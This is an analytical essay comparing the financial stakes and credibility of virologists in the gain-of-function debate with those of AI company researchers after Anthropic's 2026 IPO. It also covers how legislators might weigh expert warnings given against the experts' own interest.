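| An important group of senior flu experts was missing, despite his efforts to get them invited. | NIH received no suggestions from him. |
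| The classified security briefing was incomplete and useless. | Several agencies gave it, and many members found it thorough and helpful. |

CIDRAP is Osterholm's centre, so it was not neutral. But its reporters set out NIH's answers at length, and Maher, writing for *Nature*, described the letter in similar terms.

Patterson made the stronger argument in some of these exchanges. Osterholm could have objected to the agenda before the meeting, and people who deal with outbreaks had some representation there. Patterson's answer about reverse genetics is less satisfying. An impartial board member who has never built a virus can question someone who has, but can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Much of the case for publication depended on how hard the experiments would be to repeat, and members without that experience had to rely on the judgment of researchers with a stake in the work.

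The researchers may well have been right. Laboratory techniques can take years to learn, and the people who use them know best where beginners fail. The board also did not simply defer to the researchers, since a third of its members opposed Fouchier's paper. Deference would probably have produced similar votes on the two papers, because researchers who favoured open publication wanted both to appear. Osterholm opposed Fouchier's paper but voted for Kawaoka's, and he told Maher that he supported this kind of research.

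The reversal also had a cause unrelated to virologists' influence. Officials had concluded that they could not quickly set up a secure way to give vetted experts the full papers, if they could do it at all. By Maher's account, this left members to choose between full publication and none. A member who still preferred a redacted version, but thought full publication was better than none, would have voted to publish. The 12 votes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of what members thought about the danger.

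By the time the board became involved, the two teams had already made the viruses, so its members could consider only what to do with the results. Fouchier told the March meeting that he had since identified another mutation, not described in the paper under review, that allowed the virus to spread between ferrets without the repeated ferret infections his team had used to adapt it. Osterholm predicted that the board would face the same argument over the next manuscript. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, thought the letter made valid points that deserved serious discussion.

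### A pause on the researchers' own terms

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped some of the work themselves. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would suspend for 60 days any research that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They assured readers that their laboratories were secure, but accepted that governments and other organisations needed time for discussion. The pause lasted until January 2013, when 40 researchers announced its end. They argued that scientists whose governments had approved the work had a responsibility to resume it. Those in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait until the US government had set its conditions.

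The researchers lost time and probably some papers to the pause, which makes it better evidence of good faith than a promise to be careful would have been. But each laboratory loses less when all of them pause than when it pauses alone, because no rival gets ahead. The researchers also decided which experiments to stop, for how long, and how much discussion was enough. A legislator could learn little from the announcement about whether it was safe to resume, because the researchers who made it wanted to resume.

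### Rival statements from different fields

Scientists disagreed more publicly over the next two years. In October 2013 the European Society for Virology wrote to warn the president of the European Commission against prohibiting this kind of research, citing its potential benefits. Two months later, scientists writing on behalf of the Foundation for Vaccine Research challenged many of those benefits in another letter. Jacobsen and colleagues, who worked at Canada's public health agency, observed that most of the supposed risks and benefits had yet to materialise. They wanted the public to help weigh them, since perceptions strongly affect what people count as a risk or a benefit.

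In July 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu, 18 people who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, issued a statement on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens. They called themselves the Cambridge Working Group and wanted researchers to curtail such experiments until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. They also wanted the experiments compared with safer ways of learning the same things.

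A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon published its own statement. Its members were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely. They thought running those laboratories well would protect people better than restricting the types of experiment allowed. They also warned that it is hard to weigh benefits against risks in advance, because the results of research are often unexpected and build up over years.

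Both statements attracted at least a couple of hundred signatures, but largely from different fields. The Cambridge group's founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the microbiologist David Relman and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, along with scholars of law and ethics. Some virologists also supported the group. Virologists and other microbiologists dominated Scientists for Science, whose founders included Fouchier and Kawaoka.

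A stake in the research could explain this pattern, if it made people think the work safer. So could expertise, if each group saw most clearly the part of the problem it knew best. Virologists work with sealed cabinets and air filters and know how well these contain a virus, while epidemiologists study what happens once a virus is out. Lists of signatures don't show which explanation is right, or how many virologists agreed with neither statement.

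The critics had funding and reputations at stake as well. An epidemiologist might gain if money moved from ferret experiments to disease surveillance, and the Foundation for Vaccine Research campaigned for spending that competed for the same budgets.

The Cambridge group asked for an assessment that other people could check, so a legislator could accept its proposal without trusting its members. Scientists for Science offered mainly its signatories' confidence. They may have been right that nobody can calculate the benefits of research in advance, but that also made it harder for outsiders to check whether their confidence was justified.

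The government moved towards the Cambridge group's position in October 2014, when it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It then commissioned Gryphon Scientific's risk-benefit assessment of 2015–2016. In December 2017 it lifted the pause, and the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

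### The virologists' case in 2023

By January 2023 the COVID-19 pandemic had made many more people suspicious of virology, and a new Congress could hold hearings on it. In *Virology under the Microscope*, Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) offered policymakers the expertise of 156 virologists. They held that decisions about safety policy "should not be legislated" because the science is so complex, and that scientists with the relevant expertise should make them "with appropriate oversight from Congress". They also acknowledged that overseeing federally funded research is part of Congress's constitutional role, so they were less hostile to outside control than "should not be legislated" suggests when quoted alone.

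Goodrum and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a virus more capable of causing a pandemic. They listed 22 useful results of gain-of-function methods, including viruses that attack tumours, a COVID-19 vaccine and better lithium batteries. The list also included the two ferret studies and an experiment that gave the SARS virus a protein from a bat coronavirus. They credited these experiments with showing, years before COVID-19, that bird flu could adapt to mammals and that bat coronaviruses endangered people. They feared that clumsy new rules would slow such research and leave everyone more vulnerable to the next outbreak.

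Goodrum and colleagues also denied that virologists judge their own experiments in isolation. Each institution's biosafety committee, which includes people from the local community, must approve genetic changes to pathogens. Experiments that might enhance a pandemic pathogen go through further government review, and most major journals screen papers for dangerous information. They accepted that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits, and that there must be a way to prevent those experiments.

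David Bahry, a biologist at Carleton University in Canada, objected in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023) that some virologists had used safe research to defend risky research. He wrote that the success of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was irrelevant because nobody had ever feared that it would cause a pandemic. He added that none of the experiments they listed that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Bahry thought the main benefit of such experiments was basic knowledge, whose uses nobody can predict. If virologists believe that this justifies the risk, he argued, they should say so openly so that the public can help decide.

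The vaccine example was indeed beside the point. A legislator deciding about a handful of dangerous experiments needs to know what those experiments have achieved, not what gain-of-function methods have achieved in general. But Bahry's test of an approved product is too strict. If the ferret studies showed health authorities which mutations to watch for, they could save lives without leading to a product. A better test is whether surveillance programmes could use the results. Osterholm doubted in 2012 that they could. According to CIDRAP, experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance or control in affected countries without major new resources.

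The research does go through layers of review, but many of the reviewers are scientists from the same or neighbouring fields. Bahry notes that the 156 signatories included editors-in-chief of American Society for Microbiology journals, and Goodrum and colleagues count those journals' screening among the safeguards. If reviewers share the applicants' blind spots, adding more reviewers achieves little, as does further agreement among experts with a stake in the work. Biosafety officers and local residents may contribute more, provided they understand the work well enough to object. To the society's credit, one of its journals published Bahry's criticism.

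Because virology is complex, Congress has good reason not to write a list of forbidden experiments, which would soon be out of date. That complexity is a much weaker reason to let scientists decide how much risk strangers should bear. Without knowing how to handle a virus, legislators could still decide who sits on a review body, what it must publish and whether it can reject an experiment.

The two sides also disagreed about how virologists had treated the question of where COVID-19 came from. Bahry recounts that in February 2020 a funder and close collaborator of the Wuhan Institute of Virology organised a letter in *The Lancet* that disparaged the idea of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory. In March, a group of prominent scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Much of the press followed their lead, and Facebook removed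 posts suggesting that someone had modified the virus in a laboratory. In May 2021, another group of scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both viable explanations.

Goodrum and colleagues maintained that most virologists had been open-minded and that the evidence best supported an animal origin. Bahry considered the origin unknown and thought the claim of open-mindedness denied what everyone remembered. Goodrum and colleagues could be right about the evidence even if some virologists had dismissed a laboratory origin too soon. But a laboratory origin would have badly damaged virology's reputation and funding, so virologists had a stake in the answer. People who later learned of that stake, and of how firmly some experts had spoken, had a reason to discount the field's next assurance.

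### Washington withdraws its trust

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. When the policy appeared in July 2026, NIH's director presented it as fulfilling his confirmation hearing pledge to oversee research strictly and openly. Francis Collins, who led NIH in 2011, had called the bird flu work a risk worth taking.

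The policy contains no estimate of how likely an accident is or of what the forbidden research might have achieved. Many virologists think the benefits of such research can outweigh the risks, but the policy's drafters substituted their own judgement that in some cases the benefits clearly don't. An elected government is entitled to make that choice for the public, but the choice is not evidence that the virologists were wrong about the facts.

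The ban doesn't cover some research that might produce a dangerous result. The U.S. government calls this potential dangerous gain-of-function research and will fund it only after a review.

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. An official at the scientist's institution certifies that the application is accurate.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering paying for the work, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the research from becoming dangerous.
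3. A single federal review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency makes the decision.

The federal body will include people from many fields besides virology, including biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health. That should make it harder for the shared interests of one field to dominate. However, the scientist applying for the grant helps write the assessment the body will read. The institution's panel consists of life scientists, and the policy only encourages institutions to add local residents. NIH will still decide whether to fund work it may have requested, though it must now get the federal body's recommendation first.

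Virologists' judgement matters most in deciding whether research needs review. The policy's test of "non-trivial likelihood" leaves out any outcome that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", and many of those experts will be virologists. The wording could therefore exclude the cases that worry the critics, such as a remote chance of a pandemic.

The policy gives scientists a financial reason to be candid. A researcher who falsely answers "no", or who fails to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous, could lose federal funding for up to five years. Suppose the review body audits a quarter of all "no" answers, the most the policy allows, and each audit has a one-in-five chance of exposing a wrong answer. The expected loss from a false "no" is then 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 years, or three months of funding, and the federal review that follows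 an honest "yes" takes about as long. If audits were rarer or less thorough, a purely selfish researcher would do better to answer "no". Institutions can lose their funding too, which gives them a reason to check their researchers' answers. Cautious researchers may instead report harmless projects or abandon them.

The new system did not start on time, at least at NIH. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned date. That matches a 120-day deadline in the policy for agencies to issue guidance, which fell on 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change. It included other NIH notices issued as late as 16 November, but no NIH guidance on applying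 the policy.

The delay hasn't allowed the suspended research to resume. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the projects NIH had flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, traces the suspension to an NIH notice of June 2025. By late November 2026 it had lasted about 17 months. Researchers whose projects the new policy might allow after review could do little but wait, and they had already lost more time than in the voluntary pause of 2012.

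Microbiologists objected mainly to the policy's scope. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

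The society represents many of the scientists whose funding is at risk, but its complaint that the policy is too broad is plausible. One of the seven outcomes in the policy's definition is a change in the range of hosts a virus can infect. Virologists often adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines and drugs, and that changes the host range. The policy covers such work only if it could also do serious harm to society, but researchers can't be sure how reviewers will apply that condition.

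Some people without virology grants share ASM's concerns. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a California hospital and thinks that ending the funding undermines the main defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant in San Francisco, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Their views are useful because they have less to gain from the experiments than virologists do, but running a hospital's infection control doesn't show what a ferret study can contribute to a vaccine. Legislators could learn more by asking ASM to name the experiments that the policy would stop and the vaccines or treatments that depend on them. Scientists in other fields could then check those examples.

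## AI researchers, equity and salaries

Unlike virologists, many AI researchers have savings that depend on what investors expect their employer to earn. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, became the first frontier AI company to trade on a stock exchange, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). To list, Anthropic had to publish how much equity its staff held, so outsiders can now measure the staff's stake in at least one AI company.

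### What employees own

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which in this case averaged $2.91. At the IPO price, this equity was worth nearly $250 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so if they held all of it, they would have an average of about $44 million each. But early employees hold far more than recent recruits, and some of the equity may belong to people who have left.

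Cameron cites an outside, model-based estimate that the listing made nearly every employee a millionaire, and that 600 early employees now hold more than $100 million each. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* points out that the company disclosed too little about individual holdings for anyone to count its centimillionaires. The total is more certain. Staff have about 2.9 billion options and share awards outstanding, so each $1 change in the share price changes their paper wealth by about $2.9 billion. The seven co-founders' shares, about a tenth of the company, were worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price.

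The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day but had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday, Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) reported. Employees' equity therefore lost more than $41 billion on paper in three trading days. Teleborsa mentioned a wider sell-off in technology shares amid growing doubts about AI safety. It didn't show that those doubts caused the fall, but an employee might reasonably fear that voicing such doubts would cost colleagues money.

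OpenAI is still private. It filed IPO papers confidentially in June 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out listing that year. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). That month OpenAI raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Secures $15B Funding at $1.25T Valuation Amid Anthropic IPO Buzz*, which cites CNBC.

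While OpenAI stays private, its employees sell their shares mainly through tender offers, as Anthropic employees did until this year. The table draws on reports from Mint, IBTimes UK, and The Decoder (*Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). The $7 billion figure originally came from anonymous sources.

| Share sale | Total | Price or company valuation |
|---|---|---|
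| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | not given |
| Anthropic, 2025 | several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion valuation |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion valuation |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion valuation |

In Anthropic's 2025 share sale, people with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million. OpenAI's cap for its October 2025 sale was $30 million per person. According to press reports, more than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the cap. Those 75 would have received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, and the others an average of roughly $8 million each.

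Salaries are small compared with equity, although the leading companies advertise research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Researchers at Google and Meta also receive shares, but those companies earn most of their money from advertising. A law that delayed the next frontier system would probably do less harm to their share prices than to the value of Anthropic or OpenAI.

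### How vesting ties people to a company

Vesting is the gradual transfer of promised shares to an employee. Suppose a company promises a researcher 48,000 shares, worth $83 each, that vest in equal monthly amounts over four years. After 18 months the researcher owns 18,000 shares, worth about $1.5 million, and would forfeit the other 30,000, worth about $2.5 million, by leaving. If a new safety law cut the share price by a fifth at that point, the researcher would lose about $800,000 on paper across vested and unvested shares.

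AI researchers with unvested shares have a reason to keep their jobs, and so to stay on good terms with the managers who could fire them. Researchers who own vested shares have a financial interest in the company's success until they sell, even if they have moved to a university or a government agency.

Anthropic employees hold large financial interests in the company, both vested and unvested. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 June 2026 the company's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than employees would have to pay to exercise them. About $50.1 billion of that had vested, and the other $48.1 billion still depended on conditions such as staying in the job. The company also expected to record another $23.7 billion in costs for shares it had promised to staff, over an average of about 2.1 years. That period is a rough guide to how long existing awards will continue to give employees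 a reason to stay.

An employee's paper wealth may not show how exposed they are to a fall in the share price. An early employee with options to buy shares at $2.91 would still be rich if the price fell to $40, while a recruit with options to buy at $80 would gain nothing by exercising them. The recruit might therefore worry more about a restrictive law, despite having far less money at stake.

A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares, but most are bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Eligible Anthropic staff could transfer up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day, and can transfer another 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the releases continue until after the results for the second quarter of 2027. An Anthropic employee who advises Congress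 this winter will probably still own shares they cannot sell.

Many employees may not want to sell their shares. Those who sold in the April 2026 tender offer received $25.91 a share, less than a third of the IPO price seven months later. But large payouts can also weaken a researcher's stake in the work. Someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares is financially secure enough to resign or offend an employer, while a junior virologist with a mortgage may not be.

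### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

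Altman wrote the day after the report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents containing the provision, some with the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The documents also gave OpenAI wide power to stop former employees from selling their shares. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

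Altman may not have read everything he signed, and nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat. But people who believed the threat had a reason to keep quiet whether or not the company meant it. Before the reversal, the lack of criticism from former employees was therefore poor evidence that they had few concerns, and outsiders could not have known this because the agreement was secret.

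OpenAI dropped the provision, but companies can still limit what their researchers tell outsiders. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies keep inconvenient findings private through non-disclosure agreements and by requiring staff to get approval before they publish. It cites four Meta employees who gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that it would have deleted such data only to protect minors' privacy. Most of the paper's examples concern social media, but the same rules could stop a safety researcher at an AI company from publishing a worrying test result.

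### University researchers

Academics who study AI understand the technology, and few of them hold large amounts of AI company stock, so they might seem to be ideal advisers. Most also do their research without acknowledged industry funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share acknowledging industry money rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

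These figures are a lower bound, because Gnewuch and Ruas counted only the funding that authors acknowledged. A company can also employ one of the authors, lend computers, or hire the doctoral student who did most of the work. Researchers who looked for financial ties of any kind found many more. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This should worry legislators, because papers on this subject are the most likely to inform a law.

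Computing power may matter more than money. Training a frontier system takes far more of it than a university can afford, so academics usually depend on the company that built the system for access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology researchers to climate scientists in a world where only oil companies had the data on fossil fuels. The comparison slightly overstates the problem for AI, because anyone can test a publicly released model and some companies publish models that others can run and modify. But outsiders can't test a system before its developer gives them access, and they can't see the results of the company's own tests unless it shares them.

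AI companies also hire from universities. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry. An academic who hopes to join a company, or whose students hope to, has a reason to avoid making enemies there. This interest doesn't appear in a paper's acknowledgements, and an academic can have it without ever applying for a job.

Companies can influence academic opinion without telling academics what to conclude. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process called industrial selection, in which a company finds scientists who already hold views it likes, funds them, and leaves them alone. Suppose ten researchers study whether a type of AI system is dangerous, and four honestly think it isn't. If a company funds only those four, they will publish more papers, train more students and win more promotions. In a decade, most researchers in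 the field may think the system isn't dangerous, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers with a stake can also choose methods that favour one answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that a Meta study looking for benefits to users' well-being accepted results that had up to a 10 per cent chance of arising if there were no real effect. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated with academics, used a stricter standard. In one of them, people who stopped using the platform were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The researchers counted this as not significant, though it would have passed the test in the well-being study. The stricter standard is defensible because a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by chance. But readers noticed nothing wrong with either choice until someone compared them.

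### A larger stake than the virologists', held by fewer academics

An AI company employee can gain far more from continued work than a virologist can, because equity, unlike a grant, can triple in value if the work succeeds. If the government banned a virologist's experiment, the virologist could still teach, treat patients or study a less dangerous virus.

The AI employee's stake is also concentrated in one company. The virologists whose work is in question depend on the National Institutes of Health, so a policy change there can affect them all. An Anthropic researcher's wealth depends on Anthropic, so they would gain from a rule that hurt a competitor and lose from one that hurt only Anthropic. Legislators who want evidence of one company's weak safety practices can therefore ask someone who works for another, though that witness has a reason to exaggerate. Testimony from rivals is less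 useful for dangers common to every frontier system.

University AI researchers resemble the many virologists who never do transmissibility experiments. They have some interest in staying on good terms with their funders, but most would keep their jobs if training the largest systems were banned. Some might benefit, because companies would stop outbidding universities for staff and computers. A legislator can find more people in AI than in virology who understand the hazardous work without depending on it. But these academics often know less about the newest systems than company employees do. A virologist who leaves transmissibility research can still read a ferret study in full, whereas AI companies leave much of what they learn about their systems unpublished.

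### Do researchers with a stake see less danger?

The experiments on auditors and forensic experts suggest that having a stake can shift judgement, so one would expect AI company employees to rate the dangers lower than similarly skilled academics do. The large surveys of AI experts provide little evidence on whether this is true.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. These numbers sound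 more extreme than they are, because a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts may have worked for organisations with a commercial interest in AI. They collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which they think limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity may well have made people more candid. But reporting answers only in aggregate prevents readers from seeing whether company employees answered differently, and any bias remains in the average.

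A pooled average can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 40 of the 272 experts worked for AI companies and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, while the other 232 put it at 23 per cent. The average would be about 21 per cent, close to the real result, and readers could not tell from it that the company employees' estimate was less than half that of the others.

In a much larger survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. That median also combines the answers of academics and company employees. The survey missed some of the people with the largest stakes, because they don't publish at conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas note that companies such as OpenAI release most of their research through their own channels.

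Even if a survey reported answers by employer, readers couldn't separate the stake's influence from the effects of self-selection and better knowledge. The surveys of toxicologists have the same problem. Company employees may know about safeguards that outsiders haven't seen, but they have also used systems that the public hasn't, which might make them more worried. If employees and outsiders gave the same answer, the stake could still have had an effect, because greater knowledge of the dangers could have raised the employees' estimates by as much as their shares lowered them.

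### Playing down danger and exaggerating power

AI companies have an incentive to make their technology sound safe, because frightened legislators might restrict it, and to make it sound powerful, because investors pay for future earnings. A more powerful technology is usually more dangerous, so these incentives can bias estimates of the risk in opposite directions.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, can be read as playing down the dangers of AI or as being candid about them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Yet the company also warned investors that AI could lead to new bioweapons and evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control",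 as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported. Such warnings are weaker evidence of candour than they look, because leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus invites lawsuits from shareholders.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic in effect described a $40 trillion opportunity, its estimate of the value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. According to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, the company predicted that AI more capable than top human experts would "become widely available within a few years", and concluded by looking forward to "an age of miracles". Anthropic could be right, but employees whose shares are valuable only if something like this happens are poorly placed to notice if progress is slowing.

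Both biases can affect a single estimate without being detectable in the total. In an invented example, two researchers estimate the chance that a company will, within ten years, build a system able to escape human control, and then the chance that the company would lose control of such a system.

| | Company researcher | University researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company builds such a system | 80% | 40% |
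| Chance of losing control of it | 5% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 4% | 4% |

The company researcher and the university researcher both put the overall risk at 4 per cent, so a survey that asked only about overall risk would find perfect agreement. But if the company researcher is right about how fast the technology is advancing and the university researcher is right about how hard it is to control, the risk is 8 per cent. If the university researcher is right about the speed and the company researcher about control, it is 2 per cent. A legislator would learn more by asking about capabilities and control separately, and by discounting optimistic answers to either question from experts with a stake in the work.

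Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to encourage regulation that would burden smaller competitors. A company might prefer strict rules if it could afford to comply and its rivals couldn't. This suspicion is more plausible for licensing and testing requirements than for a halt to training, which would hurt large companies most. Ng had a stake too, since he invests in AI start-ups that such rules might burden.

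The organisations that warn about AI also depend on funders. Their donors often already think the technology is dangerous, and an organisation that concluded otherwise might struggle to raise money. Some donors also profit from AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A group that relies on such a donor might hesitate to criticise a company the donor has invested in but be quick to criticise others. Companies can also sponsor research on risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

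Most of these interests are much smaller than an AI company employee's. A non-profit analyst who changed sides might lose a job paying an ordinary professional salary, but could probably find a better-paid one at an AI company.

### Researchers who joined because they feared AI

Many people at AI companies would object that this account has their motives backwards, because they believed AI could be catastrophic before they owned any shares and joined a company because they thought they could make AI safer from the inside. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic partly for this reason. On the day it listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named loss of control among the risks and promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic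 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

This is a serious defence. People who choose to work in a field are usually more relaxed about its dangers than outsiders are. But if fear of AI drew people into AI companies, self-selection would have had the opposite effect there, and the staff might be more worried than the average computer scientist.

Someone who fears AI but helps to build it needs a further belief to justify the job, usually that others will build it anyway and that it is better for careful people to get there first. A financial stake could make this belief harder to question without reducing the researcher's fear of AI. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust such a researcher's view that AI is dangerous than the view that the researcher's own company should keep building it.

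The defence also applies to some employees better than others. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five of the current staff joined after 2024. By then it was obvious that the company might make people rich. Many recruits may have shared the founders' fears, but others may have wanted an interesting, well-paid job, so a legislator can't assume that a witness joined for the founders' reasons.

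Altman has acknowledged that ownership can affect decisions about safety. In November 2026 he said that being a listed company had real drawbacks when crucial safety decisions were pending, and that some things were easier for a private company, according to askanews' *OpenAI, Altman*. He had made a similar argument to staff in June. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay its IPO, because it was losing money and Anthropic's growth looked stronger, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

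Anthropic tried to deal with the problem by giving some power to people without shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested" trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders, and employees will get a special class of stock with votes on a few. By thezvi's reading of the rules, the founders and employees, who do have a financial stake in the company, can together overrule the trust.

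## When insiders warn against their own interest

Engineers at an AI company who call its products dangerous are hard to accuse of greed, because they may lose money if the public comes to fear those products. Such a warning is a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker if people believed it. It can carry more weight than the same warning from a neutral expert, because someone with a stake in the work has a reason to stay quiet unless the evidence of danger is strong.

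### Why courts accept damaging admissions

American judges normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot question the absent speaker. But federal judges make an exception for some statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. If a man told a neighbour that he owed his business partner $50,000 and then died, the partner could offer the neighbour's account as evidence of the debt. Under *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, the statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a note quoted by New Jersey Courts, the committee that drafted the rule assumed that people don't say such things "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

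Judges apply the exception narrowly. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police caught a man named Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted his involvement but put most of the blame on Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that admitting to a crime doesn't make the rest of a confession more credible. The court wrote that an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth" (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

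An apparent admission may also benefit the speaker. The drafting committee warned that a suspect in custody might confess and implicate someone else to "curry favor with the authorities". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that passage in 1981. In criminal cases, the amended rule requires judges to consider any other evidence that supports or undermines a confession.

A legislator can similarly ask what an expert lost by giving a warning, which parts of it caused that loss, whether the expert gained anything, and whether other evidence points the same way. Good answers show that the expert believes the warning, but not that it is correct. The committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception and memory among the things to judge in any witness, and honest people make mistakes in both.

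### How much one warning should count

Take again the legislator who is 70 per cent confident that a line of work is safe. A disinterested expert would warn against it 10 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. If this expert gives a warning, the probability that the work is safe falls to

(0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.07 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.23.

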